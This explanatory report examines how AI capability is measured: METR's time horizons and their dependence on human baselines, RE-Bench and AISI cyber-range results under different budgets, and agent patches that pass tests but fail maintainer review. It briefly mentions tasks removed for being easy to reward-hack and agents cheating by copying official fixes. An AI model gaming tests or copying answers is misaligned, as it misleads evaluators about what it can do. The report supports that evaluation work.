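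They also calculated an ability score for each AI model from its results on all the tasks, without converting the score into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on its tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are somewhat wrong.

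The relationship between time and difficulty could bend again for longer tasks, and a straight-line fit would hide the bend. The relationship may also be weak in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's own study of video understanding, which found a low correlation between how long tasks take humans and whether AI succeeds at them.

### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, of which only 14 took people eight hours or more. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because instructions were confusing, scorers had errors or a task was easy to reward-hack. This raised the total to 228 and the number of long tasks to 31. METR then retested 14 models.

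| Model | Version 1.0, minutes (95% interval) | Version 1.1, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes without any change in the model. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. It had also moved its tests to different software, which lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. Of five models tested on both the old and new software, only GPT-4o and o3 showed a statistically significant difference in scores.

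The new estimates were lower for old models and higher for recent ones, so the trend became steeper. From 2023 onwards, the 50% horizon doubled every 165 days in version 1.0 and every 131 days in version 1.1. The starting date of the trend affects the doubling time even more. METR's best-known doubling time, about seven months, covers 2019 to 2025 and is the same in both versions, partly because version 1.1 reuses the old estimates for the earliest models. From 2024 onwards, the doubling time in version 1.1 is 89 days. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.5 if it doubles every seven months and about 17 if it doubles every 89 days.

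By spring 2026, the suite was becoming too easy to measure the best models' horizons reliably. None of its tasks took people more than 30 hours, and METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 that took at least eight hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 extended to 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A model that passes nearly every task would get similar results whether its horizon was 20 hours or 200.

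### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from TH2, a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) combined these results with other tests of skills relevant to AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarises reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year.

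Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) makes this look almost unchanged from the original chart by giving the original doubling time as four months. That matches version 1.1's figure for 2023 onwards, but METR announced a doubling time of seven months in March 2025.

A model with a time horizon of one 40-hour work week succeeds on about half of its attempts at tasks of that length. If its curve were as steep as the first curve fitted for GPT-5, its 80% horizon would be only about seven hours, or one working day.

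Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If they are as uncertain as the estimates METR examined in March, a task listed at 40 hours could easily take a person from 10 to 160 hours. Errors on individual tasks partly cancel out when METR fits the curve, but a bias shared across tasks does not. If experts systematically guessed twice the true time, the horizon would also be twice as long as it should be.

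Such a bias would affect the trend much less. If every task length were doubled, every model's horizon would double too and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in human times through METR's analysis. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, overestimating a model's horizon by a factor of two puts it only 3.6 months ahead of its true place on the trend. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the trend's slope.

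The update also included tasks that cannot be scored automatically. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful enough. Faisal nevertheless reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

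These results fit a common explanation for the rapid growth in time horizons. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Newsroom America notes that such training is harder where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Progress on the tasks used to measure time horizons may therefore carry over only partly to work that requires judgment. METR has too few judgment tasks to show how quickly models are improving at such work, and these tasks do not measure it on the time horizon's scale of hours.

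Company data also suggest much shorter horizons on everyday work. Faisal describes an analysis by the author and investor Ramez Naam, who used internal figures published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Naam put the 80% horizon at about 9 minutes for real tasks at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or about 5 and 11 hours. The two sets of estimates differ in tasks and success criterion as well as workplace, so the gap does not show that METR's curve is wrong by those factors. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when reviewers judge their work as a whole.

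## How the human baseline changes METR's time horizon

METR states time horizons in human working hours, so each figure depends on which people it timed and which of their attempts it counted. Timing slower people, or counting their failed attempts, increases the recorded task times and therefore every model's time horizon, even though the models' test results have not changed.

### Who METR times

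METR hires contractors who work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. It pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other testers.

For its 2025 paper, METR collected more than 800 timed human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Its own staff did the shortest tasks, which take seconds, and succeeded on 236 of 249 attempts. Contractors did the longer tasks and succeeded 286 times. The paper gives the number of their attempts as 454 in one place and 558 in another, so their success rate was between 51% and 63%.

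The contractors have never seen the code before, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and describes a two-hour task as one such a person could finish in two hours. An employee who knows the project would often be faster, because they remember earlier bugs and know where to look. METR designs its tasks to need little of this background, but newcomers still lose time. Its researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, testers often spent 25% to 75% of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

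### How much faster people work in familiar code

METR used real issues from one of its own software projects to measure the advantage of knowing the code. The project's maintainers recorded how long they took to fix each one, and contractors then attempted some of the same issues. The maintainers graded every fix from 0 to 1, reviewing it as they would any proposed change to the code.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Difference | Grade of the contractor's fix |
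|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 76 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 64 minutes | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 88 minutes | 0.75 |

METR summarises the gap as a factor of 5 to 18. It also tested three models on these issues and found that the contractors' times predicted the results better. OpenAI's o1, for example, had a time horizon of 39 minutes, so it should usually have managed a five-minute fix. It did well on two of the five-minute issues but scored zero on all eight attempts at issue 11, which took a contractor an hour and a half. METR concluded that time horizons correspond better to a newcomer's work than to an experienced employee's.

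If the factor of 5 to 18 applied at every task length, a two-hour horizon would correspond to only 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. But in all four cases the contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer, which looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code than a constant multiple. An extra 80 minutes would matter little in a 40-hour task. However, longer tasks may require more knowledge of the code, and four pairs of timings are too few to separate these explanations.

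On the other hand, METR thinks the testers are probably much better than the average software engineer, which shortens the recorded times. METR (2026) adds, in a January note by one of the paper's main authors, that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

### Only successful attempts set a task's length

METR calculates a task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, excluding failed attempts. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four attempts per task. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had too few successes or no valid timing, so it used an expert's estimate. In the 2025 paper, researchers based such estimates partly on the times of similar tasks and on trial runs that checked whether the task worked.

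Suppose five people attempt a task. Three succeed, after one, two and four hours, and the other two give up after five and eight hours.

| Rule | Recorded length |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the successful times (METR's rule) | 2 hours |
| Ordinary average of the successful times | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Geometric mean of all five times, as if the two failures had finished when they stopped | 3 hours 10 minutes |
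| Time by which at least half of the five had finished | 4 hours |

The last rule is a simple form of survival analysis, which treats giving up after five hours as evidence that the person needed more than five. It gives an estimate of the task's length twice as long as the one from METR's rule, so a model that succeeds on half of its attempts at such tasks would have a horizon of four hours instead of two.

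Which rule is better depends on why people fail. Failed attempts are evidence that a task is long if people worked sensibly and ran out of time, but they are weak evidence of how long a suitable person would need if people lacked the right expertise or got bored. METR found that a substantial fraction of failures came from lack of expertise or boredom. Its payment scheme contributed, because testers could often earn more by guessing quickly or giving up and moving on to another task. METR also had a practical reason to ignore failures, because estimating how the chance of success rises with time spent would take many more attempts at each task.

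METR accepts that its rule makes tasks look too short. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of the testers succeeded and the recorded time comes from the faster or more capable ones. But METR also warns on its website that its recorded times probably overestimate how long an expert would take. The times can be too short for a typical newcomer to the code and still too long for an expert who already knows it from their usual job.

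The choice of average has a smaller effect. METR uses the geometric mean because human times vary by multiples and a few are very long, and because the geometric mean better predicts the models' results. According to an estimate in the METR note, using the arithmetic mean would lengthen the recorded times by about 25%.

### The testers' own time horizon

METR also calculated a time horizon for its testers, including their failed attempts, as it does for models. Their success rate fell to 50% on tasks of about an hour and a half. METR had expected a horizon of around eight hours, because it paid testers for up to eight hours per task.

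OpenAI's o3 reached the human testers' horizon of an hour and a half in April 2025, and GPT-5 passed it in August. METR does not take this to mean that AI had overtaken professional programmers on these tasks, because it considers the testers' horizon artificially low. Many of the testers' failures came from the way METR paid them. METR had also checked that every task was possible by having someone complete it at least once, but it did not use those times because many of those people were its own staff or worked under different conditions.

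A 50% success rate is a more demanding standard than it sounds, because METR's testers, given a single attempt and METR's incentives, failed more often than they succeeded at tasks longer than an hour and a half.

### Comparing models with human reliability at each length

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on LessWrong, uses these human failures to define a different horizon. This horizon is the task length at which the curve METR fitted to a model's success rate crosses the one it fitted to the testers' success rate. The model is more reliable than the testers only on tasks shorter than that. GPT-5's curve crossed the testers' curve at about 4.5 hours, roughly twice the model's 50% horizon.

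The argument for this measure is that people also become less reliable as tasks get longer. METR requires the same 50% success rate at every length, but nobody has shown that people could achieve it on month-long tasks of the kind its trend implies. On the testers' fitted curve, success falls to 22% at 16 hours and would be about 3% at one month if the curve continued unchanged. A model that succeeded on 10% of month-long tasks would then be more reliable than the testers, although its 50% horizon would be far shorter than a month.

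By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Over a year, horizons would grow by a factor of about 80 at the first rate and 3.4 at the second. Both rates come from the same test results, so the faster rate does not mean the models improved faster.

The difference comes from the geometry of the curves. With h for the 50% horizon and b for the steepness of each curve, as in METR's formula, the crossing point t* is:

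log t* = (b_model × log h_model − b_human × log h_human) / (b_model − b_human)

The models' curves have usually been steeper than the testers', but the difference in slope has been shrinking. As it approaches zero, so does the denominator, and the crossing point goes to infinity. A small change in either curve can then change the horizon enormously.

This happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Its slope was almost the same as the testers', so its horizon was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. If the testers had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon would have been 36 minutes. The post's author does not take the larger figure literally and concludes that METR needs better human baselines.

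METR's main objection to using the testers' success rates applies here too, because METR's payment scheme encouraged people to give up on long tasks. To address this, the post estimates when models would overtake people at every task length if the human baseline were stronger. The projected date is September 2026 with the measured success rate of 22% at 16 hours, December 2026 if that rate is raised to 50%, and April 2027 if it is raised to 80%.

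These dates are less sensitive to the baseline than the horizons are, but they depend on a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. In the post's analysis, this curve fitted better than steady exponential growth, but that result depended heavily on which models were included. The projections also extend the human curve far beyond the longest tasks people attempted. METR ignored failed attempts when setting task lengths, and the measure uses those lengths, so it does not correct the resulting bias.

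Comparing models with people at each task length is a sensible way to test whether AI has reached human level, but METR's human data are too weak to give a reliable answer.

### Why the trend is sturdier than the level

METR calculates its confidence intervals as if each task's human time were exact. In the reanalysis of 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the estimated lengths, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but doubling times changed by less than 10% because the ratios between models' horizons stayed nearly the same.

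The table applies these percentages to the work-week horizon (taken as 40 hours) in METR's November 2026 update. It shows when the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, if it kept growing at a steady rate.

| Assumption | Horizon in November 2026 | One-month horizon reached |
|---|---|---|
| Human times as recorded, doubling every 3.6 months | 40 hours | July 2027 |
| Failed attempts raise horizons by 28% to 47% | 51 to 59 hours | May 2027 |
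| Recorded times 2.3 times too long | 17 hours | November 2027 |
| Recorded times 2.3 times too short | 92 hours | February 2027 |
| Human times as recorded, doubling every 7 months | 40 hours | February 2028 |

The large errors in human times change the current horizon by more than a factor of five from one extreme to the other, but they shift the date when the horizon reaches the target by only about nine months. Returning to METR's original doubling time would delay that date by seven months even if the human times had no error, and by longer for a more distant target.

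An error in the recorded human times changes the measured doubling time when it affects long tasks differently from short ones. Over the full history the effect is small, because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings. If the recorded times were accurate for the shortest tasks and gradually became twice too long for the longest, they would add one doubling to those 13, making the measured doubling time about 7% too short.

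Recent trends cover fewer doublings, so the same error has a larger effect on the estimated doubling time. The METR note says that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the 2025 paper, doubling every 3.5 months. If the human times were right for short tasks but double the true values for the long tasks that determine the latest horizons, the true growth would be threefold, with a doubling time of 5.7 months, and much of the apparent acceleration would disappear. If the long-task times were instead half the true values, the doubling time would be 2.5 months. The note credits METR's Tom Cunningham with pointing out this weakness, which arises because most of the long tasks have no measured human times.

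When METR applied its method to SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues, horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The human times for SWE-bench were estimates, and they were too short for the easiest tasks. METR thinks this made the weaker models' horizons too short and so exaggerated the growth.

How testers are assigned to tasks could also distort the trend. METR tries to match testers to suitable tasks, so the strongest people may have worked on the hardest ones. Their times would then understate the length of hard tasks relative to easy ones, and horizons would be growing faster than METR estimates. Ignoring failures tends to have the same effect, because failures are more common on long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not test for differences in the testers' ability and asked METR for the data. The finding that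 doubling times change by less than 10% therefore does not account for this bias.

Even an accurate record of past growth doesn't show how growth will continue. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, fitted four models of the trend to the version 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates of past growth, but their forecasts differed greatly.

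### What a better baseline would require

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) used a checklist to review 115 human baselines in AI research. They found that the methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure differences between people and AI. They also recommend ways to design, carry out and report baselines.

METR clearly defines its comparison group as skilled newcomers and explains what that group represents. The design's weakness is that it has few human timings. If a task has four attempts and some fail, its estimated length may be based on only one or two people, and most of the longest tasks have no human timings.

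METR generally gave people the same instructions and tools as the agents. It recorded the contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating, and excluded attempts in which they used forbidden AI tools. Conditions varied between parts of the suite. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, people could use AI tools and had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR set each task's length at eight hours and used the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours as the pass mark for models. If AI help raised those scores, it also raised the pass mark.

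The timing rules also differed. For the shortest tasks, the clock started after the person had read the general instructions, whereas times for the longer tasks included such overheads. METR saw a jump in the models' success rates at about one minute, where the shorter set of tasks ends and the longer set begins. Part of that jump may come from the timing rules rather than the tasks' difficulty.

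METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, which allowed outsiders to recalculate the horizons and find out how much they depend on the human times. To check the remaining bias, outsiders would also need to know which tester attempted each task and how that person did on other tasks.

Measuring long tasks better would take many more hours of human testing. Four eight-hour attempts at each of the 31 long tasks in version 1.1 would take about 1,000 hours. Four attempts at each of 20 week-long tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human testing in the 2025 paper. METR could instead time people on a random sample of the long tasks and use the results to correct its experts' estimates for the rest. It would need to pay testers to persist, or some would again give up early.

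## Research engineering and simulated cyberattacks under different time and computing budgets

METR measures the length of a task in human hours, but an agent attempting the task has its own limit on time, tokens or money. Comparing people with agents therefore requires choosing which resource to give both sides equally, and how much of it. On METR's RE-Bench, published in November 2024, agents beat human experts when both had two hours per task, but narrowly lost when both had eight.

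### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

RE-Bench has seven machine learning engineering tasks, such as making a training script run faster. METR later counted five of them in its analysis of Claude Opus 4.6. Each task comes with a working but weak starting solution, and the score depends on how far a person or agent improves it. Because the tasks use different units, Wijk, Lin and colleagues, who built the benchmark, converted the results to a common scale on which the starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. If the starting solution were 20% accurate and the reference 60%, a solution with 40% accuracy would score 0.5. Solutions better than the reference score above 1.

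Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The researchers compared the experts' average scores with those of the best agents at three total budgets.

| Total time per task | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as people |
| 8 hours | People scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | People scored twice as high as the best agents |

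The ratio of the agents' score to the people's fell from 4 in the first row to 0.5 in the last. Agents found quick improvements and then ran out of ideas, while people started slowly but kept improving.

The longer time budgets combine separate attempts. For an eight-hour budget, for example, the researchers could give an agent 16 half-hour attempts from the same starting point and keep the best score, rather than let it work for eight hours without a break. This resembles pass@k, with a graded score in place of pass or fail. It is a realistic way to use an agent on RE-Bench because the agent can see its score as it works, so picking the best attempt takes no extra judgment. The human result at 32 hours also came from the best of several eight-hour attempts, so it doesn't show what one person would achieve in four working days.

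Splitting the budget into many short attempts helped the agents. In the blog post *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr explains that a single attempt usually stopped improving, but the best score kept rising as the number of short attempts grew. The team had expected that score to level off too.

The two-hour comparison may understate what people can do in two hours. METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who has a day, so a person two hours into an eight-hour attempt may score lower than they would with a two-hour deadline.

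Newer models often match or beat the average human expert's eight-hour result. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*, a collection of results from METR's published test runs, gives pass rates of 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6, where passing means at least matching METR's eight-hour human average. These rates do not show how far Opus 4.6 exceeded that average, or whether it would also beat the best of several experts at 32 hours.

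### Three ways to score a simulated network attack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first access to full control of a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI usually gives each model ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each and records how many steps each attempt completes.

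In a March 2026 paper describing the range, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues at AISI reported that no model had finished it and that the best attempt had reached 22 steps. A month later, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model averaged 22 steps and finished three times out of ten. In July, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*.

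| Model | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Most capable US models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The same ten attempts by Mythos Preview can be reported as an average of 69% of steps completed, a best run of 100%, or a 30% success rate. Three attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

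The average number of steps completed can show progress before any model finishes, but the steps are not equally hard, so completing 16 is not necessarily half the work. The steps also come in sequence, so a model that gets stuck gets no credit for skills it would have needed later. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office network that came first.

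The best run shows that a full attack is possible, which matters to someone who needs to succeed only once. The best result tends to improve with more attempts, even if the model stays the same, so it's a poor basis for comparing models that had different numbers of attempts.

Of the three measures, full completions are the closest to a usual success rate, but ten attempts give an imprecise estimate. A model that fails all ten could still have a success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Opus 4.6 and Kimi K3 have nearly the same average, and Kimi K3's one completion is weak evidence that it is more likely to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be due to chance, but the Cooling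 Tower completions, the first ever, are harder to attribute to chance.

### How results change with more tokens

In the March 2026 paper, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the average number of steps completed by up to 59%, and Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16. Completing a whole attack depended even more on the budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model had finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

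This favors one long attempt over many short ones, the opposite of RE-Bench. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but on this evidence none of the ten would finish, because each has to repeat the early steps before it can reach the later ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern across several benchmarks. Splitting tokens among separate attempts helped most on questions that a model answers without tools and least on tasks where an agent gradually changes a computer system or a body of code.

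AISI has also seen large effects from raising the token budget on shorter cyber tasks. With the security company Irregular, it found that models could solve about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens (AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*). The best models' 80% time horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million.

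A low token limit also hides some of the progress between models. Longer tasks take more tokens, so the limit stops agents on the longest tasks first, and newer models are the most likely to have solved those tasks with more tokens. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found that the growth trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. For example, a doubling time of five months at the lower limit would be about three months at the higher one.

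Even so, AISI continues to use the 2.5-million-token limit for its long-term trend. The fixed limit allows comparisons with older results, and without it the best models solve so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. But the limit understates what OpenAI's GPT-5.5 can do. The model solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

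More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

### AISI's results for late-2026 models

By autumn 2026, The Last Ones was too easy for the best models, partly because AISI had planted a route to success in it. AISI spent five months making a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. An attempt succeeds if the model gains administrative control of the company's research systems.

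AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both of these OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so its true success rate is at least 78%, at 95% confidence. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of the 12 runs it started, and an infrastructure problem stopped the other, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Excluding the stopped run, which gives 11 of 11, is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the model.

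Reporting the best run instead of a typical one also changes the reported speed and cost. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, uses the fastest run, which lasted 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's.

Some conditions made the test easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists several of AISI's reservations. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was also small and had no cloud services. The results are strong evidence of rapid progress since The Last Ones, but they do not measure the success rate against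 a company with an active security team.

### Equal time, equal money or equal attempts

Equal clock time is a sensible standard when there is a deadline, such as when a company must repair a fault within a set number of hours, but it can be a poor measure of ability. If AISI had stopped every Zero Energy run after 24 hours, more than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes would have been failures.

Agents given the same time limit may work for different lengths of time. On PostTrainBench, agents have ten hours to improve a language model, but some stop after two to four hours on average, and joelbkr thinks they would do better if they continued. On PaperBench, which involves reproducing machine learning research, people scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long and their score was the best of three attempts.

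A company choosing between hiring people and running agents should compare them at equal cost. In July 2026, METR proposed doing this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR calculated the horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

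METR used interviews and estimates of past work to put the human cost of making the training 1% faster at about $2,500, or 16 hours at $150 an hour. It then spent up to $10,000 on each of six agents. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest, because its improvement of about 1.3% would have cost $3,300 in human labour.

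The result depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost moves Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120 and changes which model is ahead. Both agents made most of their progress early and then improved slowly, so a small change in the human line can greatly move the point where the lines cross, as it did with Claude Opus 4.5's 800,000-year horizon. If agents beat people at every budget, the lines never cross, and METR suggests comparing what each side spends to reach the same score.

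Money is also a better measure than tokens when other costs are large. Computing for experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most NanoGPT runs, so a comparison based on tokens alone would have left out most of the cost. Token prices also vary widely. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 100-million-token attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

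Giving each model the same number of attempts makes sense for comparing reliability, or when each attempt carries its own risk, as when a failed break-in could alert the defenders. It can mislead when the question is about cost, because one model's attempt may cost many times as much as another's. But the cheaper model does not necessarily do better at equal cost. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, and 71 attempts would achieve little if DeepSeek V4-Pro always got stuck at the same step.

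### What a well-funded attacker could obtain

An attacker can exceed the evaluator's token limit or make more than ten attempts. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If evaluators tested the model only at the lower budget, they could place it below a danger threshold that it would cross at the higher one.

The number of attempts can have just as large an effect. At $150 an hour, a 20-hour attack by a human expert would cost $3,000, enough for about 35 full attempts by Opus 4.6. Suppose each attempt had an independent 5% chance of finishing The Last Ones. There would be a 60% chance that ten attempts all failed, so AISI's result of no completions in ten is compatible with a 5% success rate. An attacker who made 35 attempts would have an 83% chance of finishing at least once.

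The Last Ones has no penalty for setting off alarms. Against a real company, retrying would help an attacker less if defenders noticed the failures or the model kept repeating the same error.

Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is high at a very low token limit because hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the limit rises, then increases again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The limit with the lowest cost per success is the cheapest for an attacker who wants one success, but a richer attacker may accept a higher cost per success to complete tasks that are impossible at that limit.

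McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results across a wide range of budgets. Results at high budgets are evidence about well-funded attackers, and those at low budgets show what people with little money could do. If performance is still rising at the highest budget tested, the score is only a lower bound. In AISI's experiments, attempts limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average. Five attempts at each of 71 tasks would therefore cost around $3,600, which a government institute can afford. Finding the limit of performance on the hardest tasks costs more because it requires many longer attempts.

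AISI noted that, besides more computing, better supporting software or a person guiding the agent could improve the results on Zero Energy. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

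## Software patches that pass tests but are not accepted

Software is hard to score because a change to a program can do what it should and still be unfit to use. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in an open-source project. Three possible success criteria are that the fix passes the project's automatic tests, that a maintainer (someone who helps decide which changes enter the project) would accept it, and that the agent produced it without cheating. If the agent cheats by copying the official fix from the internet, the result will probably meet the first two criteria, but it is no evidence that the agent can fix bugs.

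### The same changes scored by tests and by hand

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the first two criteria on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues. METR then checked the agent's code using hidden tests that the developers had written for their own solutions.

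The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's staff picked one attempt at random for each of 15 issues and checked it by hand for five kinds of defect. They judged none of the 15 changes ready for a maintainer to accept, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Defect | 11 changes that failed the tests | 4 changes that passed the tests |
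|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few new tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other poor code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every change had at least three of these defects. Apart from errors in the core function, the defects were about as common in changes that passed the tests as in those that failed. In one case, the agent wrote a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji. METR found that the function worked as well as the human version, but that it lacked adequate tests and documentation and duplicated code already in the project.

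METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to bring one of the 15 changes up to standard. The average was 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the other 11. Since the original developers took 78 minutes on average, starting from one of the four might have saved about two-thirds of the work, even though all four count as failures under the acceptance criterion. These estimates are very rough. METR's staff made them by comparing each change with the human version, and the four issues where the agent passed the tests may have been quicker to resolve than average.

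Fifteen changes are also too few to estimate the acceptance rate precisely. With no successes in 15, the true rate could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. For changes that pass the tests, it could be as high as 53%. In a comment on LessWrong, METR advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously. Both projects also have strict documentation and testing rules, which many other software jobs lack.

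### Real maintainers review SWE-bench Verified

In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) had maintainers review the patches. The study used SWE-bench Verified, which scores each patch with two sets of tests, as Epoch AI explains. Tests in the first set fail before the bug is fixed and should pass afterwards. Tests in the second set pass beforehand and should still pass afterwards, which shows that the patch has not broken anything they cover.

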